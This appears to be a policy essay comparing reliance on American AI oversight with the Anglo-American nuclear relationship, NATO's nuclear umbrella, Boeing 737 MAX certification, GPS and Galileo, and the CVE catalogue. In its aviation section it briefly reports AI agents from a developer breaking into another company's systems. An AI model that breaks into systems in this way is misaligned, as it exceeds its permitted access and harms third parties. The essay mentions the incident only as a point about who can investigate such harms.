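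Both agreements were secret, and neither went to Congress. On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The law banned sharing "restricted data" about atomic weapons with any foreign country and made no exception for Britain. The arrest of a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union had made such an exception harder to defend. Few members of Congress knew of any promise to Britain. Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have acted differently if he had seen the Quebec agreement.

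In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. NATO didn't exist yet, and the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Britain. For reasons of prestige, ministers also did not want the Americans to have a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Britain's bargaining position remained weak while it had no bomb, and in January 1948 it gave up the right of consent that Churchill had won at Quebec in return for a limited exchange of technical information.

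Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. That October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which suggested that its missiles could soon reach American cities. President Eisenhower now wanted to pool allied science, and Congress amended the law in July 1958. The amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement within days.

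Britain got full American cooperation back after twelve years, once it had shown that it could manage alone. In the repeated game, its bomb had raised *v*, the value of its cooperation to the guarantor, and Sputnik raised it further. The two effects are hard to separate because Britain's hydrogen bomb tests and Sputnik came in the same year. But the amendment's wording is good evidence that British skill mattered, because France was also an ally in 1958 and got no such agreement.

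Even then, Britain still depended on its guarantor. Since the 1960s, American missiles have carried the warheads on its submarines. The arrangement has survived many quarrels between the two governments, and in 2024 they removed the clause that required them to renew part of the 1958 agreement every ten years.

In 1943–1944, Britain made the mistake of accepting secret promises from a president that Congress could override by passing a law. The arrangements in place when Britain's AI institute lost access to new models in 2026 were better known but no more binding. To be readmitted under the 1958 amendment, Britain also had to meet the demanding condition of being able to make the weapon. By contrast, its AI institute can currently test frontier models but not build them.

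### Why a nuclear promise is hard to believe

Most American allies did not build a bomb. They relied on extended deterrence, in which one state threatens to fight in order to prevent an attack on another. People often call the American version a nuclear umbrella.

The threat was fairly believable while the Soviet Union could not strike back at American territory. By the early 1960s it could, and a president who used nuclear weapons to save West Germany might lose American cities. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. No treaty could settle this, because an American president would have to decide after the attack, when retaliation might only make things worse for Americans.

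Deterrence can work even when the promise is doubtful. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from conquering an ally and lose *D* if the guarantor retaliated, which it would do with probability *p*. The attacker stays at home if

*p* × *D* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *D*).

If *G* is 5 and *D* is 95, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker. But the ally has good reason to be unhappy with 5%. It can't be sure that the attacker has made the same calculation, and if an attack comes anyway, there is a 95% chance that its protector won't retaliate. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, thought that deterring the Russians took only 5% credibility, while reassuring the Europeans took 95%.

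The United States used several methods to close this gap. It kept about a quarter of a million troops in West Germany for much of the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the small Western garrison in Berlin, which could not have held the city against a Soviet attack. But an attack could kill thousands of Americans, which a president could hardly ignore. Troops stationed near the border therefore made it harder for the United States to stay out of a war. Patell and Guest find that paying for the upkeep of a foreign base can't show an adversary that the guarantor is restrained. An ally worries instead that the guarantor will stay out of a war, so the troops at the base matter more to it than the cost of upkeep.

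America also stationed nuclear weapons on allied soil, with about 7,000 in Europe by around 1970. Allied aircraft would have delivered some of them, but American officers kept custody of the warheads. An ally could refuse to fly a mission but could not order one. From 1967, the allies could also discuss targets and policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. This gave West Germany information and a regular hearing, which most of those who rely on others for AI oversight lack, but the American president still made the final decision.

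### Those who built and those who did not

France decided not to rely on these measures. In 1956 American pressure had forced it and Britain to end their attack on Egypt, and many French leaders concluded that American and French interests could easily diverge. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, but it stayed in the alliance. A Soviet leader thinking of attacking France therefore had to worry about two nuclear powers, so the French force backed up the American guarantee as well as providing a substitute for it. The force could also be fairly small, because it only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth.

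West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. American protection, including troops stationed in the country, reassured the West Germans. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that American threats to withdraw that protection also did much to keep West Germany from seeking its own weapons.

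South Korea came closer to building a bomb. In 1970–1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops, one of the two divisions stationed there. President Park Chung-hee then began a secret weapons programme and tried to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium. He cancelled the purchase in 1976 under heavy American pressure. The following year President Carter revived Korean doubts about American protection by announcing that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops. He suspended the plan in 1979.

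South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme because it feared the United States would abandon it, but Washington was able to stop the programme because South Korea still depended on American protection. A client that begins to build its own capacity should expect its guarantor to have similar leverage. The guarantor may offer more reassurance or threaten to withdraw immediately, and the client is most vulnerable before its own capacity is ready.

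### How often states honour alliances

Cases like these can't show how reliable alliances usually are, so political scientists have counted how often allies keep their commitments. An early study by Alan Ned Sabrosky (1980) found that allies fought alongside each other in only 27% of the wars that called for it. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell thought this was unfair to the allies, so for *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) they read the treaties and recorded what each one required. A treaty that promised help against Russia, for instance, would not oblige anyone to join a war against Italy. They found that from 1816 to 1944, states kept their promises 74.5% of the time when war broke out.

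Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018). They found that states honoured about 50% of their alliance commitments overall, but the rate fell from 66% before 1945 to 22% afterwards.

| Study | Period | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | About 50% |
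| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, earlier part | Before 1945 | 66% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, later part | 1945–2003 | 22% |

These studies count only alliances that a war put to the test, so the 22% does not mean that the United States would have abandoned West Germany four times out of five. An alliance that deters every attack is never counted, while a weak one may invite an attack and then fail. The low figure after 1945 may partly reflect how well the strongest alliances deterred war. A client also can't use any of these numbers directly as *p* in the rule *p* ≤ *c*/*L*, because *p* is the chance that the guarantor fails at some time during the life of the client's own capacity, including all the years when nobody attacks.

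The figures on how often allies keep their promises are still a useful warning. The most quoted one, roughly three in four, covers a period that ended in 1944, and even at that rate about one client in four would not get the help it was promised.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber combine data on many countries from 1945 to 2000 with a close study of South Korea. They found that states with a security guarantee were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, after allowing for other influences. This fits the South Korean case, where the nuclear programme began as American troops left. It is harder to know how much of the effect comes from reassurance, because a guarantor can also threaten the state it protects. Guarantees also do not always prevent proliferation, since France built its bomb while in NATO.

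### Europe and South Korea since 2025

Doubts about American protection have revived these old choices. In March 2025 President Macron offered to open a debate on using the French deterrent to protect European allies, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should consider its options for nuclear defence. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, announced in February 2026 that he had begun confidential talks with Macron about European deterrence.

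A French umbrella would have the same weakness as the American one. Macron has kept France in sole control of the decision to use its weapons, so a Pole could ask whether he would risk Paris to defend Warsaw. France is closer to the danger, which may make its promise easier to believe, but its arsenal is far smaller. A second guarantor would help Poland mainly because an attacker would have to worry about another government's decision. Britain is hedging by working with both France and the United States. About two weeks before its declaration with France, it announced that it would buy American aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs.

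About 76% of South Koreans supported building their own nuclear weapons in a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul. That support may shrink once people consider sanctions or the loss of American protection, and the government has not adopted the idea. But it has moved closer to being able to build a bomb. In November 2025 the United States backed South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines, and a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing of spent fuel. Both could shorten the time needed to build a weapon without breaking any promise. Two months later, the new American defence strategy described South Korea as capable of taking the main responsibility for deterring North Korea, with "more limited" American support.

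### Restraining the guarantor's own industry

A nuclear umbrella deters attacks by a third country. West Germany and the United States both wanted to prevent a Soviet invasion, and they disagreed mostly about how much risk Americans should take to do so. A country that relies on American AI oversight also wants protection from outsiders, such as criminals with a stolen model. But many of its worries are about products that American companies sell, and addressing those requires the United States to impose costs on its own industry. A president who wants those companies to stay ahead of China may be willing to defend an ally from hackers and still let a developer release a poorly tested model.

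Broken promises are also easier to detect under a nuclear guarantee than under AI oversight. An ally that is invaded knows the guarantor has broken its promise if nobody comes to help, whereas a hospital in Leeds may learn years later or never that an American agency skipped a test on a new model. This makes broken promises about AI harder to punish.

Some of the Cold War methods have rough equivalents in AI oversight. Americans use the same models as their allies, so a dangerous flaw threatens hospitals in Ohio too. This shared danger works a little like stationing American troops near an ally's border. It works less well when the United States can protect its own citizens separately, as it can with an export order aimed at foreigners. A joint planning group could let allies discuss which tests to run and what counts as an unacceptable risk. A copy of a model in an allied data centre would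 resemble the American nuclear weapons on German soil if the ally held one of the keys.

None of these methods would have let West Germany stop an American weapons programme, and West Germany never needed to. The 1946 plan was meant to restrain the guarantor, the United States. It would have transferred the Los Alamos laboratory to an international body, but the United States offered this only on terms that let it keep its bombs until every other country had submitted to control.

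## Aircraft certification: relying on the FAA and on Boeing

Aircraft certification routinely requires the United States to restrain an American company for the benefit of foreigners, which the nuclear umbrella never did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, decides whether Boeing's airliner designs are safe, and airlines in Jakarta and Addis Ababa rely largely on that decision when they fly them. The FAA leaves much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Foreign passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX therefore depended on both the American government and Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

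### How one country's certificate works in another

View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) distinguishes the three main approvals an airliner needs. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the rules. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can keep building aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

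Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, member countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the issuing country's standards are at least as strict as a common minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets that minimum.

A country that wants to register a foreign-designed aircraft also has to decide how far to rely on the foreign type certificate. A large authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) "validates" an American certificate by examining features that are new or that European rules treat differently, and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA does the same for Airbus, under an agreement in force since 2011. Many smaller countries don't have the engineers for this and accept the American certificate as it stands.

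Relying on the FAA saves other countries a great deal of work, since certifying the MAX took about five years. Any country can still keep a type of aircraft off its register and out of its airspace, even if the FAA considers it safe.

### How the FAA hands work to Boeing

American law lets the FAA delegate tests and inspections to qualified private people. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit whose members act for the FAA while the company employs and pays them. After the crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities examined how this had worked on the MAX in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they had five Boeing aircraft programmes to cover.

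At the start of a project, the manufacturer writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA keeps some of this work for its own engineers and delegates the rest to the company's unit, which it audits. On the MAX, it delegated acceptance of about 40% of the plans at first and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents for flight-control software called MCAS, but later delegated those too.

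The joint review did not object to delegation in general. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack, and the reviewers thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000 engineers. Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire on a huge scale or certify far fewer aircraft.

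This is delegation in the principal–agent sense, because the FAA can instruct the unit, audit it and take work back. But to use those powers well, the FAA had to know which work was dangerous.

### How the danger of MCAS went unrecognised

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX had larger engines in a different position than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions, and Boeing wrote the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the aircraft met the oncoming air at too high an angle, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one.

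Because the MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, Boeing needed only an amended certificate. The FAA's Changed Product Rule requires engineers to reassess only the parts that have changed and the areas those changes affect. The joint review found that the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule dealt poorly with how changes add up and interact.

Several people at Boeing saw signs of trouble. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from about 600,000 pages of records, gives this sequence:

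- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA representatives agreed.
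- In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off.
- In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, the FAA granted Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash.

AIN (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not rated an MCAS failure as catastrophic, so its engineers felt able to rely on one sensor. Boeing sent the FAA its formal risk assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, and the FAA issued the certificate on 8 March 2017. FAA managers said this timing wasn't unusual, but according to the joint review, it was much too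 late for the FAA to influence the design.

Investigators disagree about the underlying cause. The House staff blame "regulatory capture" and describe FAA managers overruling their own experts at Boeing's request. They also cite a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the FAA representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure". The joint review puts more weight on poor information and a small, inexperienced office. The second report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general partly supports both accounts. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegated staff were not independent enough.

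Both explanations are probably right, but they call for different remedies. Hiring more engineers would achieve little if managers overruled them, and even fearless managers would need to see the safety analysis. The joint reviewers believed the design of MCAS would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying it.

An Indonesian regulator could not have found the flaw by reading the FAA's files. The reviewers concluded that even the FAA's technical staff would not have learned about MCAS's signal inputs or the limits of its power from the documents Boeing submitted.

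### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the remedy. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

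On 7 November, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA also estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That estimate became public only in December 2019, so foreign authorities had to decide whether to keep trusting the aircraft without this important evidence.

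On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Better maintenance might have prevented the Lion Air crash, but it would not have fixed a design in which one bad sensor could force the aircraft into repeated dives. Some people blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor record. The EU had banned it from 2007 to 2016, and a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair turned out to show another aircraft. However, both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and American pilots had praised Ethiopian Airlines' training.

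### Who grounded it first

On 11 March, the day after the second crash, China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the MAX. The FAA meanwhile notified other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia and the EU suspended MAX flights on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review had found no systemic problem and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the FAA did so a few hours later, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

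The countries that grounded the aircraft first had little evidence that the FAA didn't also have. Everyone knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed shortly after take-off. The FAA wanted data showing a common cause before it grounded the aircraft, while the other countries wanted reassurance before they let it fly. Their approach makes sense when grounding an aircraft for a few days costs money and a third crash could kill 150 people.

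China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have had other reasons for acting quickly. But Australia, Singapore and the EU were friendly to Washington and reached the same conclusion.

### Europe checks for itself

EASA had accepted the MAX in 2017 based largely on the FAA's work. In September 2019, its director told the European Parliament that EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any work to the FAA. EASA also wanted a broader review of the flight controls, a full understanding of both crashes, and proper training for pilots. Its own test pilots flew the modified aircraft a year later.

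EASA let the MAX return ten weeks after the FAA did, on slightly different terms. European crews could pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, but at first they could not use one kind of high-precision landing approach. Boeing also agreed to develop an extra source of data to check against the two sensors. According to the House staff, Boeing managers had rejected a related idea, a computed backup for airspeed, in 2013 because of its cost and because it might have required pilots to train in simulators.

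A separate test also made a country less dependent on the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests during this second certification. Any country that relied entirely on them would have based its decision on tests that Boeing had influenced.

| Authority | Stopped flights in 2019 | Cleared the MAX to return |
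|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March | September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March | February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March | November 2020 |

The 20 months that NBC Bay Area gives for the worldwide grounding of the MAX fits only the American dates. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023. It is hard to tell how much of that delay was about safety, because a client can also use its power to ground an aircraft for bargaining.

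The FAA had invited foreign regulators, including China's, to examine its work in the joint review, a sign of how much had changed. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. But no major authority stopped accepting American certificates altogether. Foreign regulators checked more of the FAA's work, especially on flight controls, and kept relying on the agency for most of the rest.

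### Reform, a missing panel and the return of Boeing's powers

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The law prohibits interference with the company employees who act for the FAA. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings on critical features.

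Reform of the Changed Product Rule has been slower. In February 2021, the inspector general made 14 recommendations, including one to update the rule. That recommendation was still open in June 2026.

The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. From November 2019, its own inspectors issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, and from February 2022 they did the same for the 787, which had production defects. Even so, on 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX soon after it left Portland. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2024). Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing.

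An FAA inspector would have issued the final certificate for that aircraft. The FAA's decision to take back final approval did not help, because the bolts sat behind the cabin wall and the mistake was made earlier, on the production line. That October, the inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the FAA identifies and resolves production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. The FAA did react faster than in 2019, grounding most aircraft of that version the day after the accident.

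The FAA returned Boeing's powers in stages. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials had tried to return them in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on three inspections. In a more careful attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two aircraft in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025. The FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" for both over eight months, and let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026.

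Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test whether an agent works as carefully as its principal. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, the results might have shown it. But similar results could also mean that both sets of inspectors miss the same things, as two AI testers with the same blind spots would. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and could have inspected more carefully then.

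The comparison covered how well Boeing builds aircraft, not how well it designs them. MCAS was a design fault, and Boeing still cannot approve the designs of its next two MAX versions by itself. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production. After the door-plug failure, that seems a better use of their time than signing off on finished aircraft.

### Why it worked for decades, and what AI oversight lacks

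Fatal airliner crashes were rare while countries relied on foreign certificates. The joint review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The Senate Commerce Committee calls 2017 the safest year on record, with about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers, or 12.2 per billion. Much of this safety came from better engines, training and air traffic control, but the record would be hard to explain if the certificates had been poor evidence that an aircraft was safe.

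Other authorities can rely on the FAA partly because they share standards. A Brazilian engineer who reads an FAA finding knows roughly what the aircraft had to do to pass. AI oversight has nothing comparable, since most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues examined name a test without saying what counts as failure. Anyone who proposes mutual recognition of AI tests has to address these missing criteria first. Shared standards can also spread mistakes. Other authorities' rules for changed products matched the FAA's, so the joint review called for all the authorities to revise them together.

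Aviation also separates crash investigation from aircraft approval. Under the Chicago Convention's rules, the country where a crash happens leads the inquiry, and the country where the aircraft was designed takes part. Indonesia led the Lion Air investigation, with help from the American accident investigation agency, which is independent of the FAA. Indonesia published a preliminary report within a month, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019). It could therefore find out why the MAX had crashed, even though it could not have certified the aircraft itself.

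No country has such a right when an AI system causes harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside groups such as METR investigated, but they depended on OpenAI for its records. If the victim had been a Kenyan hospital, Kenya could not have demanded the agents' logs from a company in California. Publication is also inconsistent, and much of what is published comes from the developers themselves.

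Plane crashes are also easy to recognise, so authorities can count them, divide by the number of flights and see whether a guarantor is doing its job. Some AI failures are nearly as obvious, such as a break-in that the victim notices. Others may never come to light, such as slightly worse medical advice in a language that the model's developer hardly tested. The aviation industry also learns from crashes, and it took two to expose MCAS. Waiting for a disaster would be a terrible way to learn about a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

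China's decision on 11 March to ground the aircraft is the hardest part of aviation oversight to copy for AI. Governments can block an AI service, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. Grounding an aircraft stops it from hurting anyone, but a criminal abroad can still use a model blocked in Italy to attack an Italian bank. The guarantor can also block a model against its clients' wishes, as the US government did with Fable 5.

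Europe and the United States also rely on each other in aviation. Europe needs the FAA to accept Airbus designs, and the United States needs EASA to accept Boeing's, so each has a reason to treat the other's certificates fairly. An airline that stops trusting Boeing can order from Airbus, though it may wait years for delivery. In the repeated game, this makes Europe's cooperation very valuable to the United States. In AI, Europe has much less to offer in return, because it has no frontier developer whose models need American approval.

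EASA could insist on its own review of the MAX because it had the legal power to keep the aircraft out, engineers who could do the work, and a market Boeing needed. No client of AI oversight has all three advantages. Britain has skilled testers, while the EU has the legal powers and a large market.

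## Satellite navigation and software flaw records: services run by one government

Europe could bargain over the 737 MAX because Boeing wanted to sell it there. The United States also runs some services that it provides for free, so foreign users cannot bargain by threatening to stop buying them. Two such services used worldwide are the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver work out its location from satellite signals, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a shared catalogue of software flaws. Other countries and organisations eventually built or proposed substitutes for both, but for different reasons.

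### Selective Availability

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive and uses this to calculate its distance from each one. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny error in the broadcast time can make the receiver show the wrong street.

From 25 March 1990 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian signal. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, civilian positions could be wrong by about 100 metres, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing note. The errors kept changing, so users couldn't quickly average them out, but the errors followed a code that let authorised receivers remove them. The military switched the errors off in September 1990 for the Gulf War, in which many American troops used civilian receivers,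 and restored them in July 1991.

President Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the United States would stop degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000, making civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. He had promised in 1996 to do this by 2006. Officials had concluded that the change would hardly affect national security, and the United States had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a single region instead.

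In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. That made the promise hard to break, because the new satellites would lack the equipment a later president would need. The decision is a modest example of what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. But it ruled out only the worldwide errors. A country in a dispute with the United States could still lose the signal over its own territory.

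### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe decided to build its own system while Selective Availability was still in force. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) argued that Europe should not leave control of safety-critical navigation to others. It also warned that a near-monopolist might change the service or start charging for it, and that Europe might then be unable to develop an alternative quickly. European companies also wanted a share of a market that the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005.

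The Commission had first explored sharing a system, on conditions that included firm guarantees against disruption and a full European role in control. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons, though it was willing to cooperate on technical matters. Russia offered a full partnership based on its own satellites. The Commission recommended an independent European system, compatible with GPS and open to Russian involvement.

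A year later, Clinton's decision removed the most visible grievance, but Europe continued with Galileo, which suggests that accuracy was never the main issue. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) lists political, economic and technological motives for the programme, the first of which was to declare an independent European capability.

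The strongest American objection concerned radio frequencies. The United States was planning a new military signal, M-code, in a separate part of the spectrum from the civilian one, which would let it jam civilian signals in a war zone while its own forces kept navigating. If Europe put a Galileo signal on the same frequencies as M-code, the Americans could not jam Galileo without also jamming M-code. AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reports that the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to several European defence ministers in December 2001 to warn them of this. He asked them to raise it with their transport ministers, who were about to discuss the project. The transport ministers then failed to agree on it.

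The Commission called the US action on Galileo's frequencies "unjustified" but thought acceptable solutions were possible, according to Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europe risked becoming a "vassal" (Agence Europe, 2001). The US government also suggested at one point that Galileo merely duplicated GPS, according to SpaceDaily.

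Wolfowitz's military concern was reasonable, since an enemy could have used Galileo to guide missiles at American or European troops. But his letter also shows why a government that provides a service may resist even a friendly country's efforts to depend on it less. A second signal that nobody could jam would have ended American control over who could navigate in a war.

### The 2004 agreement

Late in 2003 Europe agreed to change its government signal so that it would not disrupt the American military one. The two sides then settled on a common structure for their open civilian signals, and signed an agreement in June 2004. The text, in EUR-Lex's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011), contains several promises that clients of AI oversight would like to have:

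- Neither side may restrict access to its open service, "except for reasons of national security".
- Each will try to provide that service without direct fees.
- A side that wants to change its signals has to notify the other in writing, and the other has three months to raise security or interference concerns.
- The two sides consult before setting technical standards, and keep permanent working groups on security, trade and compatibility.

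The national security exception is wide, and the promise of compatible radio signals does not apply in areas of military operations. With Galileo, Europe gained a system that the United States could not switch off, but it accepted signal rules designed to let either side prevent hostile use in a conflict. The United States did not share control of GPS before or after Europe committed to building Galileo, but it negotiated detailed rules for coexistence once a second system looked likely.

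The agreement also improved the service. The two systems use a common type of civilian signal, align their coordinates closely and broadcast the difference between their clocks, so one receiver can combine satellites from both. This helps most in cities, where tall buildings block much of the sky. The US Department of State's *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) predicted better availability, precision and robustness for people with dual receivers. Ordinary phones now use both systems. When Galileo's signals failed for about a week in July 2019, most users could carry on with GPS.

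### What Galileo cost

In 1999 the Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2–2.9 billion. By late 2000 the planned cost was €3.3 billion, and commercial operation was due to start in 2008, with no public subsidies after 2007. A private company was supposed to finance much of the system and recover its money from users.

Negotiations with the private sector stalled early in 2007. The European Court of Auditors blamed poor preparation, weak leadership by the Commission, and governments that delayed decisions in order to help their own industries. The estimated cost of development alone had nearly doubled, from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, and by the end of 2008 Europe had launched no operational Galileo satellites. Galileo began limited public service in December 2016. According to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*, French auditors put its total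 cost for 1994–2020 at about $11 billion. Galileo and a smaller companion project had started with a combined budget of $5 billion.

The Commission had foreseen part of the financing problem in 1999, when it noted that Europe would need public money as long as GPS was free. Few people pay for a second signal when the first costs nothing. If the guarantor gave its reports away, a second AI tester would also struggle to find customers, and taxpayers would probably have to fund it.

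Europe also relied on GPS during the years it took to build Galileo, its alternative. Sharing an alternative creates a new dependence. Britain, for example, helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the European Union.

### A catalogue that depends on one contract

A software flaw can affect thousands of products, and two companies may describe the same flaw in different words. The CVE programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a single number. A researcher reports a flaw to one of the programme's numbering authorities, which are mostly software companies and security organisations. The authority assigns a number and publishes a short record, and databases, scanning tools and government warnings around the world then use that number. A hospital in Leeds can use it to check whether an alert from its scanning software, a notice from its supplier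 and a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre refer to the same flaw.

By April 2026 the catalogue held about 327,000 records from 502 numbering authorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many organisations share the day-to-day work, but an American nonprofit, MITRE, runs the system. The system's only sponsor is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security.

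On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. It expected a lapse to damage national vulnerability databases, security tools and the response to attacks. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that existing records would stay online, but nobody would add new ones. After a day of alarm from the industry, CISA, whose staff and budget the Trump administration was cutting deeply, extended the contract late that night (Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension lasted 11 months (The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*).

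Members of the programme's board responded by launching the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to keep the catalogue stable and independent (Tenable, *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year*, 2025). In Luxembourg, the computer security centre CIRCL started GCVE, which lets organisations issue their own numbers without a central authority. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European database in May 2025, which an EU law had required since before the crisis. ENISA also wants more European numbering authorities inside the American programme, which would strengthen the existing catalogue.

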